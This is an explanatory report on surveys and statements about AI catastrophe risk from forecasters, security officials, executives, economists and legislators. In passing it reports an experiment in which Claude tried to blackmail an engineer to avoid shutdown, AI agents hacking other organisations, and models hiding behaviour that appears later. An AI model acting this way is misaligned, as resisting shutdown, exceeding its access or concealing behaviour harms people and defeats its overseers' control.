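People who place AI higher on Silver's scale are not necessarily more worried about it, because a technology can be as important as agriculture and do a great deal of good. In the same survey wave, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

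### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities of catastrophe in two imagined worlds. The institute asked about catastrophe in the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and defined it as in the 2022 tournament, as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In the slow world, AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid world, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

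| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts also gave a 62 percent chance that a smaller disaster driven by AI, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, would happen by the end of 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70 percent and the public at 35 percent. Much of the disagreement about the larger catastrophe was over what would follow a smaller one. Some participants expected a smaller disaster to serve as a warning and lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die.

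The speed of AI progress is probably not the main source of the dispute. Rapid progress multiplied the median expert's estimate for 2100 by five, but a very low estimate multiplied by five is still low. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, while the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, which was still six times as high.

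Even in the rapid-progress scenario, the LEAP experts' estimate of 10 percent is below the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. AI advanced remarkably in the four years between the two estimates, but the groups of experts also differed. The LEAP panel is broader, while the 2022 tournament had only 30 AI experts, many of whom may have come through effective altruism. The choice of experts can affect a headline estimate more than advances in AI do.

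#### A question that measured something else

An overall estimate of catastrophe would require weighting the slow and rapid figures by how likely each scenario is. In LEAP's first wave, the institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. The average answer was 23 percent. The report on that wave presented this as the probability that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, which the institute had not asked for.

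titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two questions have different answers. Take an expert who sees a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, 10 percent of the panel will choose it anyway. The best forecast of the panel's vote is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 percent, although the expert's own probability is 20. Another expert could arrive at the same 26 percent from quite different beliefs. Some participants probably misread the question as well, and one superforecaster has said so.

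The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question by arguing that a forecast of a vote can be scored even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. titotal accepts this but would also have asked for each expert's own probability. titotal does not think the error undermines the rest of the report.

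The episode also suggested that some of the experts' disagreement about the future is really about what AI can do now, or about what the words mean. Replying to the post that first criticised the question, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), one of the report's authors mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The critic thought the same scenario described something close to AGI.

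### An evening at Harvard

People with less settled views seem easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues. The audience then asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

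About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They rated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Sixty-one percent did not change their answer, and the change came mainly from those who knew least.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
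|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The attendees chose to come to an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and their typical estimate was already about even odds beforehand, so their answers are weak evidence about what the public or AI researchers think. The "experts" who became less worried were only two people. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because the speaker, who also co-wrote the study, plainly hoped they would. The study had no comparison group, and nobody asked the attendees again a month later.

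One result relevant to Field's survey is that, before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who hardly knew them. People who were not worried may have chosen not to attend, but the result is still a reason not to assume that teaching researchers the vocabulary of AI safety would change their minds.

### Argument, capabilities and company

Arguments seem to persuade mainly people who have not yet formed a view. Field's respondents were often unfamiliar with AI safety terms, but they knew machine learning and had opinions about it, and a short reading barely changed their minds. Months of debate also did little to change the views of the tournament's participants, who had to defend their forecasts in writing throughout.

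The effect of new capabilities on experts' views is harder to assess, because nobody can randomly assign them. LEAP's participants came to expect more of AI during nine months in which it improved quickly. That improvement is probably the main reason, though they were also reading the news and talking to colleagues. The effect on estimates of catastrophe is less clear. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers brought their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years without raising their median estimate of the chance of disaster. Both LEAP waves closed before OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in July 2026 and before the warnings of that September, so they cannot show whether an actual incident raises estimates of catastrophe.

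The evidence for social influence is the most suggestive but also the least rigorous. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Effective altruists were far more common among the tournament's worried experts than among its superforecasters. No experiment has shown whether these experts became worried through their friends or found those friends because they were worried.

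Following one's peers can be reasonable. Someone without time to study alignment learns something when a careful colleague who has studied it becomes alarmed, or stops being alarmed. But if ten researchers change their minds because an eleventh did, a survey will count eleven opinions even though only one of them reexamined the evidence.

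## What do security officials, business leaders and other scholars think?

People who work on US national security seem to think that there is a substantial chance of losing control of AI within ten years, but that an AI disaster that kills millions is much less likely. This comes from a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. There is less evidence about other elites outside AI research. Company chiefs answered one crude question about extinction in 2023, and what outsiders know of Chinese officials' views comes mostly from speeches and government documents.

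### Who took the national security survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. (Field's survey of AI researchers also had 111 respondents, but the samples are unrelated.) Eighty-seven percent worked for the US government or had done so, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. The Forecasting Research Institute helped with the survey. Its researcher Bridget Williams said at the launch that the institute had found this group very difficult to reach in the past (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

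IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150. Most participants answered online, and 16 answered in an interview. The people recruited this way were experienced but not typical. Eighty-five percent already worked on the risks and opportunities of AI. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and 16 percent named intelligence. The sample probably resembles Washington's AI policy specialists more than it resembles security officials in general, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain too many people who see AI as an important policy issue.

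IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan are less careful in the foreword. They write that the sample size was meant to keep the group from leaning too far in either direction. Sample size can't prevent that, because a thousand people recruited through the same networks would lean the same way as a hundred.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded the survey. The project began in October 2025, the same month FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the report's four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute. As with AI Impacts, though, the funding may have influenced the choice of questions.

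The survey's timing also matters. Tkeshelashvili pointed out at the launch that it opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model capable of hacking, and closed just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Losing control and losing lives

| Outcome | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents gave 10% or more |
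| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave 10% or more; 40% gave 5% or more |
| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | Most respondents gave less than 1% |

The median answer for loss of control was 33 percent, but opinions were deeply split. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, and answers clustered towards the two ends, so few people gave a figure near the median.

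The Institute for Security and Technology's publicity made the result sound more alarming. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), said that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", but 33 percent was the typical probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although someone who gives a 33 percent chance thinks it probably won't happen.

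The catastrophe question covered a longer period than the control question and included deliberate misuse, yet respondents gave much lower estimates for it. Many must therefore think that people could lose control of AI without ten million deaths. In written comments, some described a gradual loss of control, in which human oversight and skills decline as officials hand more work to AI. Others may have pictured a single system escaping from a test, although the press release describes the question as about AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it".

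These respondents were probably no more worried about mass death than AI specialists were. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That would be about 800 million people, or 80 times IST's threshold. Most of IST's respondents gave a disaster that met IST's threshold a probability below 10 percent, commonly between 1 and 5 percent.

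#### The acceptable limit

The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent set the limit below 1 percent, and 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would accept 20 percent or more. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

Of the 56 people who gave IST usable answers about both how large the risk is and how much risk they find acceptable, 34 (61 percent) put the risk at or above their own limit. This is IST's best-known finding, but those 34 people are less than a third of the full sample.

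| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The nine people in the middle row are hard to classify because they chose ranges rather than exact numbers. If a range runs from 1 to 5 percent, someone who puts the risk at 1.5 percent and would accept 4 percent chooses the same range for both questions. IST counts that person as "at or above" their limit, even though their estimate is well below it. The firmer result is that 45 percent gave an estimate clearly above the risk they would accept. IST nevertheless claimed in one chart title that "most experts" place the risk above their threshold.

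Still, 25 experienced people told a pollster that the risk is higher than the country should accept. If they meant it, they have a strong reason to want slower development. But across the whole sample, 32 percent favoured safety over speed, 29 percent favoured speed, and 38 percent wanted a balance.

### Enemies first

When respondents ranked the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second at 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third at 39 percent.

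The wording probably helped misuse, since a question about threats to the United States brings foreign enemies to mind. Everyone also saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. But Saeri and colleagues found AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at the top of their experts' concerns as well, with an international panel and no mention of any one country. (The two surveys are not wholly separate. Tkeshelashvili is one of the many co-authors of the Saeri study, a large number of whom were also its respondents.)

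Eighty-seven percent of respondents agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from public data, but only 6 percent ranked this among their top three threats. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that people lack the technical expertise to see how a capability becomes a risk. It seems at least as likely that respondents, who could pick only three threats, thought others were worse.

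Respondents had little faith in the institutions that would have to deal with AI threats. Fifty-nine percent named slow response as one of the biggest gaps in US defences against them, and 48 percent named legal and regulatory frameworks. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted a related complaint that the government cannot check what AI companies claim about their own products.

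Some of this evidence is weaker than IST's summary implies. The claim that nobody has a mechanism for acting on a warning of lost control rests on optional written comments, not on a question that everyone answered. Only 42 people, most of them cybersecurity experts, took the section that asked about regaining control of a rogue AI in cyberspace. None were highly confident that operators could do it, and about a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48 percent, said it depended entirely on how the system was built, which is a reasonable answer and not obviously pessimistic.

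Respondents across the whole sample agreed most strongly on specific limits. Ninety-six percent said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Only 10 percent would prioritize developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to build.

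### Company chiefs

In June 2023 Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, polled 119 chief executives at an online summit. Forty-two percent said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. Sonnenfeld told Egan in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that the result was "pretty dark and alarming". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that 34 percent chose ten years and 8 percent chose five, and that the respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola.

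The question was poorly designed, since a chief executive who sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction could agree that AI has "the potential" to cause it. The reported answers also combine when the danger might arrive with whether the respondent is worried, so anyone who expected it in 30 years seems to have had no suitable option. The majority's answer is also unclear. Taylor writes that the other 58 percent thought extinction could never happen and were "not worried", whereas Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* mentions only the lack of worry.

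Futurism reports that 42 percent of the same executives called the danger overblown. Since 58 percent were not worried about extinction, at least 16 percent were personally unworried but did not call the danger overblown. The poll took place about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement had put extinction on front pages, so the executives may have been more anxious than usual.

Later surveys of executives covered other topics, so they cannot show whether the 42 percent has risen or fallen. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024), in *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors*, focused their account of the next year's summit on putting AI to use. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which 82 percent of 640 chief executives were more optimistic about AI than a year earlier, and calls this optimism "a survival instinct". In The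 Conference Board's *Survey* of more than 750 chief executives at the start of 2026, 36 percent named a recession as the top economic threat. Executives were unlikely to name extinction when asked about economic threats, but the choice of questions suggests what pollsters think their clients want to know.

The heads of AI companies are a much smaller group, and the evidence of their views comes from their statements. In September 2026 Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI, which they said could outpace people's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out the harms of data centres and AI weapons while the executives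 get rich. Whether or not Lennard is right, Altman and Amodei do not represent business leaders in other industries, such as those who run supermarkets and drinks companies.

### AI against every other risk

Unlike the Saeri study, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers AI alongside war, inflation and extreme weather. The Forum surveyed more than 1,300 academics, business people, government officials and others about 33 risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies".

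| Period | Rank of AI | Top-ranked risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8th | Economic confrontation between states |
| Two years | 30th | Economic confrontation between states |
| Ten years | 5th | Extreme weather |

AI rises more places between the two-year and ten-year lists than any other risk. The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low rank of 30th on the two-year list. Respondents may see the dangers of AI as distant, or they may count them under other risks, such as misinformation (second on that list) or armed conflict (fifth). If the second explanation is right, AI's rank understates their concern.

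AI ranks 8th among risks for 2026 and 30th for the two-year period, but the rankings come from different questions. For 2026, each respondent picked a single top risk, and 4 percent picked AI. If people had chosen at random among the 33 risks, each risk would have received about 3 percent, so eighth place means very little. The rankings for longer periods use severity scores, which give a better picture of what respondents think about AI as a whole.

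Long-term concern about AI has grown, though the categories have changed. In 2022 the nearest equivalent, "adverse tech advances", ranked eighth among ten-year risks, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). AI, by then its own category, ranked sixth in the 2025 report and fifth in 2026. These rankings don't measure P(doom), because "adverse outcomes" would include lost jobs and biased software as well as extinction. They do show that a broad group of elites expects AI to be among the worst problems of the next decade but ranks almost every other risk above it for the next two years.

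### Economists and Nobel laureates

The economists on the LEAP panel gave forecasts much like those of its computer scientists, so there is little sign that economists as a whole see AI very differently. But prominent economists disagree widely. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated that year that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent in total over ten years. That estimate is hard to reconcile with AGI arriving in the early 2030s, as IST's median respondent expects.

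Other economists take the risk as given and ask how much it would be worth paying to reduce it. Charles Jones of Stanford published a model in 2024 in which AI brings very fast growth and some chance of extinction. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, a society would rationally accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for growth of 10 percent a year. If people value extra income somewhat less once they are rich, the acceptable risk falls steeply. IST's respondents may likewise disagree about the acceptable limit because they differ over what the benefits are worth, not over how AI works.

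Jones argued in 2025 that the United States had in effect given up about 4 percent of a year's output to fight Covid-19, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3 percent of the population. Since many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, he thought comparable spending could be justified. His argument depends on the experts' estimates, and he did not claim to have an independent one.

Most evidence of what Nobel laureates think comes from public statements. Five laureates signed FLI's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Laureates are also among the more than 300 signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which a coalition of AI safety groups launched at the United Nations in September 2025. The Red Lines call seeks a binding agreement by the end of 2026. It covers dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, so a signature does not show which of them the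 signer fears. A Nobel prize is also weak evidence of expertise on AI risk unless the winner has worked on AI, as Hinton has.

In 2017 *Times Higher Education* asked 50 laureates to name the biggest threat to humanity. About a third named population growth or damage to the environment, nearly a quarter named nuclear war, and about 4 percent named AI. That was five years before ChatGPT, and the answers would surely be different now, but nobody can tell from a list of signatures how different they would be.

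### China

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have publicly accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe. After a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 and teaches at Tsinghua University, joined Bengio and others in warning that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed the 2023 extinction statement.

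Chinese authorities have used similar language. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that includes the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a limit that 96 percent of IST's respondents later supported.

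Official documents show what a government is willing to say, which may differ from what its members believe. A committee can list a risk just for completeness, and Chinese officials have little freedom to contradict an agreed position in public. A government can also accept the risk but reject the proposed remedies, as China's hostile response to the September 2026 calls for pacing showed.

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers, respondents with first degrees from China expected high-level machine intelligence in 28 years, while those with first degrees from the United States expected it in 76. Many of the Chinese graduates may have worked abroad, and the question was about timing, not danger. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from a sample of Americans, such as IST's, to elites elsewhere. Fifty-four percent of IST's respondents thought AI would increase the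 risk of escalation between the United States and China, and it would be useful to know how many of their Chinese counterparts agree.

### How much depends on who is in the room

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people they had invited, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in that field and in AI safety. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. The lowest estimate was 5 percent, about the usual figure for AI researchers.

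Three groups have now answered nearly the same question about extinction or disempowerment.

| Group | How they came to answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Published at one of six leading venues | 16% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Accepted an invitation to a summit on existential risk | 34% |
| Audience at Harvard, March 2026 | Came to hear the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 51% |

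The questions differed. The Harvard audience, for example, had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Two and a half years of AI progress also separate the first group from the others. But a simple example shows that selection alone could produce most of the difference between the groups.

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, and 900 put the risk at 5 percent while the other 100 put it at 25 percent. A summit on existential risk attracts 50 of the 100 more worried experts and 9 of the other 900. A survey at the summit would find a median estimate of 25 percent, compared with 5 percent across the field, even if everyone answered honestly.

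IST's recruitment was less selective than the summit's but probably had a similar, smaller effect. The worried people may still be right, since they may know things that other researchers don't. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a certain set of ideas, then given them essays promoting those ideas before asking for their opinions. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays.

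The guests were also less single-minded than their estimates suggest. 43 of the 59 wanted the community working on existential risk to put more effort into scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, such as a permanent dictatorship. On average, the guests leaned very slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, almost entirely because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Some guests may have thought that they had to cut one cause to fund another. They may also have felt that misaligned AI already gets most of the field's attention, so even someone who considered it the greatest danger could want additional money to go elsewhere.

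## What do legislators believe, and how has that changed?

By late 2026, many members of the US Congress had said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (short for existential risk), Amram (2026) counted 42 senators in the next Congress and 120 members of the House of Representatives who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. In January 2026, Zephaniah Roe had found only about 20 members across both chambers who took even the prospect of AGI seriously. Because Roe and Amram counted different things, the large gap between their figures may not reflect how much Congress changed. Neither could measure what members privately believe.

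### Why researchers grade speeches

Researchers rarely survey legislators, partly because so few answer. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a survey emailed to all 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021, which received 129 replies, a little under 2 percent. At that rate, a survey of the 535 members of Congress would get about nine replies. Aides may have written some of the replies, since the survey went to legislators' offices. Answering can also be politically risky, since an opponent might run an advertisement quoting a member of Congress who gave extinction a one-in-ten chance.

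Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) knew of only one earlier survey of US policymakers' opinions on AI when they wrote *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. That survey covered local officials and asked mainly about uses such as self-driving cars and automated surgery.

For Congress, people instead collect speeches, interviews and posts, and grade each member against a written scale. Language models have made this cheap, and Roe's review of the whole of Congress cost a few hundred dollars. But the grades depend on what members say publicly, so a senator who is very worried about AI but keeps quiet gets the same grade as one who has never thought about it.

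### Two counts of Congress

Roe had Anthropic's Claude search the web for every member's statements on AI. An OpenAI model then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they saw AI as a competition with China. Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members. Most of the others mentioned China, and the most conservative members were the most likely to talk only about China.

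| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What put a member in the count | Taking AGI seriously | Taking catastrophic risk seriously (grade A or B) |
| Who graded | Claude searched, GPT-4o scored | Claude, then a person |
| Human checks | Some quotations and scores | Nearly every senator, the House less thoroughly |
| Result | About 20 members of both chambers | 42 senators and 120 House members |

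Subtracting the first result from the second would be a mistake, because a member can take AGI seriously without fearing it. Of the 21 members Roe named, seven were concerned mainly with winning the AI race, so at most 14 belong in a count of people worried about catastrophe. Conversely, a senator who fears that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a virus could presumably get a good grade from Amram without expecting AGI.

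A legislator can also take a risk seriously without thinking it likely. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning, has said that Congress can't ignore even a 1-in-1,000 chance of the end of humanity, because "one in a 1000 happens". That may not be his own estimate, but the typical AI researcher's estimate is 50 times as high.

The searches also differed, as Amram included Twitter posts and probably used a better model. If 100 members had said something alarming by January and no others did so afterward, a January search that found half of them would give a count of 50, and a November search that found four in five would give 80. Counts like these also tend to rise over time, because a member who made one worried speech in 2023 can stay on the list without mentioning the subject again.

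There is some evidence that method matters this much. In mid-2026 a reporter for NOTUS, a Washington news site, tried to sort members of Congress by their attitude to AI and found enough material on 256 of them. Months earlier, Claude had found substantial statements from about 380. The record of members' statements can only grow, so the reporter and Claude must have used different standards for how much material was enough.

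Still, the number of worried members very likely rose. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had hacked other organisations, Rep. Casar's office published a letter asking the Speaker of the House for open hearings with the heads of AI companies. Semafor reported that the warnings of September 2026 had "jolted awake" some lawmakers. Roe has published the code for the January review, and rerunning it would cost about $300. Applying the same instructions and model to statements from each period would give a much better estimate of the change than comparing the two published totals.

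### How members spoke in June 2025

On 25 June 2025, a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The hearing was about competing with China on AI, but many members also talked about losing control of AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, hearing transcript, 2025).

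Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said companies should not release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe". He also warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Jack Clark of Anthropic whether he should worry about an experiment he had read about, in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that developers can hide such behaviour in a model, and that a team would need about a month to test for it. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

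Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. He concluded that "We have got to win", then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project".

One witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, tried to distinguish an ordinary contest with China for economic and military advantage from a race towards superintelligence. He called the second race "humanity against time", because people might lose control of superintelligence whichever country built it. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, followed up on that risk, asking whether any country, "including our own", could lose control of a system that the whole world would then have to deal with. Her time ran out, so she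 requested written answers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, agreed with Beall that AI able to build its own successors would be a red line, then closed by repeating that the country had to win.

A member can consistently fear AI and be eager to race if they think the most dangerous system would be a Chinese one. But the combination makes these speeches hard to grade. Johnson could count as alarmed or as a supporter of racing, depending on which sentence the grader weighs more. Of the 16 members present, Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran are on Roe's list of people who take AGI seriously, Tokuda largely because of the question she asked as her time ran out. Torres is not on the list, although he called the race for superintelligence a new strategic arms race.

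Ten months later, some Republicans were asking blunter questions. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill people, but that the government should fund serious safety research. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) shows that members also asked about fake pornography, chatbots in government offices, energy use, and how a district might attract AI companies. Crane's question is an example of a legislator raising catastrophe in public, but one member's question can't show a trend.

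### The parties agree more on the danger than on the remedy

When NOTUS sorted 256 members of Congress by their views on AI, nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent held the other party's majority view. Members interviewed for the NOTUS article remembered more cooperation between the parties a few years earlier. In 2024, a House AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations.

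These categories mostly reflect views on regulation. The reporter usually classed members as critical if they sponsored safeguards or made sceptical remarks, and as positive if they sought deregulation. A member who fears extinction from AI but distrusts government could therefore be classed as positive.

The reporter also emailed every member to check the result, and the replies show how much statements depend on the audience. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices objected. One was Dave Min of California, who had said at the April roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not address AI's effects. His statement to NOTUS praised "tremendous innovation" before mentioning safety and jobs. The only Republican office to object said its member was very positive, not mixed. It is unclear which of Min's two statements is closer to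 his private view, so a grader who had found only the first would have rated him confidently and might have been wrong.

Confidential surveys of state and local officials suggest that the parties differ less about AI's risks than about what to do. In the state survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose "major concern" over "easy enough to handle" as the better description of AI's social and ethical risks. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Hatz and colleagues similarly found that local officials' party affected their views on policy more than their expectations of what AI would do. Roe's scores for Congress only partly fit this pattern. Members of both parties took AGI seriously, but most of those who scored highest on existential concern were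 Democrats.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how state legislators argued over particular proposals. In Idaho in 2019, a proposal on software that assesses defendants before trial caused a dispute when its supporters talked about racial bias, but passed with support from both parties once they talked about transparency instead. The researchers concluded that legislators cooperate more easily on a problem that seems new than on one that resembles an existing dispute. By that reasoning, loss of control should be easier to keep out of party politics than biased hiring software, since neither party has an established position on it. But the proposed remedies usually involve formal regulation, which already divides the parties.

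### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Local officials are the only group of US politicians who have answered the same questions about AI before and after ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues used CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys elected officials, to question random samples of officials from counties, towns and townships. They received 524 complete responses in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later.

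| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

This 20-point rise in pessimism is large for one year and too big to be due to chance, though each survey used a new sample, so we can't tell which officials changed their minds. AI researchers' estimates of how likely an extremely bad outcome is did not rise over roughly the same period. The questions differed, but it seems that people who learned about modern AI from the news became more pessimistic in 2023, while people who worked on it did not.

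The survey did not ask about extinction. The closest question was whether AI would make war between great powers more likely; 56 percent of officials thought it would, and about a quarter felt unable to judge. More officials expected increased surveillance (83 percent) and misinformation (69 percent). Just over half did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Although these officials wanted AI to be regulated, 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to face any decisions about it in the next few years.

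### Stories and facts

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether anecdotes or evidence better engaged state legislators on AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to send more than 7,300 state legislative offices one of six emails each, assigned at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed competition or ethics. They then recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

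Compared with a plain email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, a difference too small to matter. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Ethical and economic arguments worked equally well. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) adds that this was true for both parties. Offices were more responsive in states that had not yet legislated on AI and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions.

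A click shows that someone in a legislator's office was curious, but not that the legislator's views changed. None of the themes the researchers describe was extinction, and they sent the emails a year before ChatGPT was released. The experiment is still useful because they assigned the messages at random, which nobody seems to have done with legislators and catastrophic risk.

### Briefing the British parliament

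ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has tried to persuade British parliamentarians one at a time. Its staff contact them without an introduction, explain the risk of extinction in a meeting, and ask them to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026 the group reported 125 signatories from several parties. Ninety-three were at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures.

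The statement first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a request that the government keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

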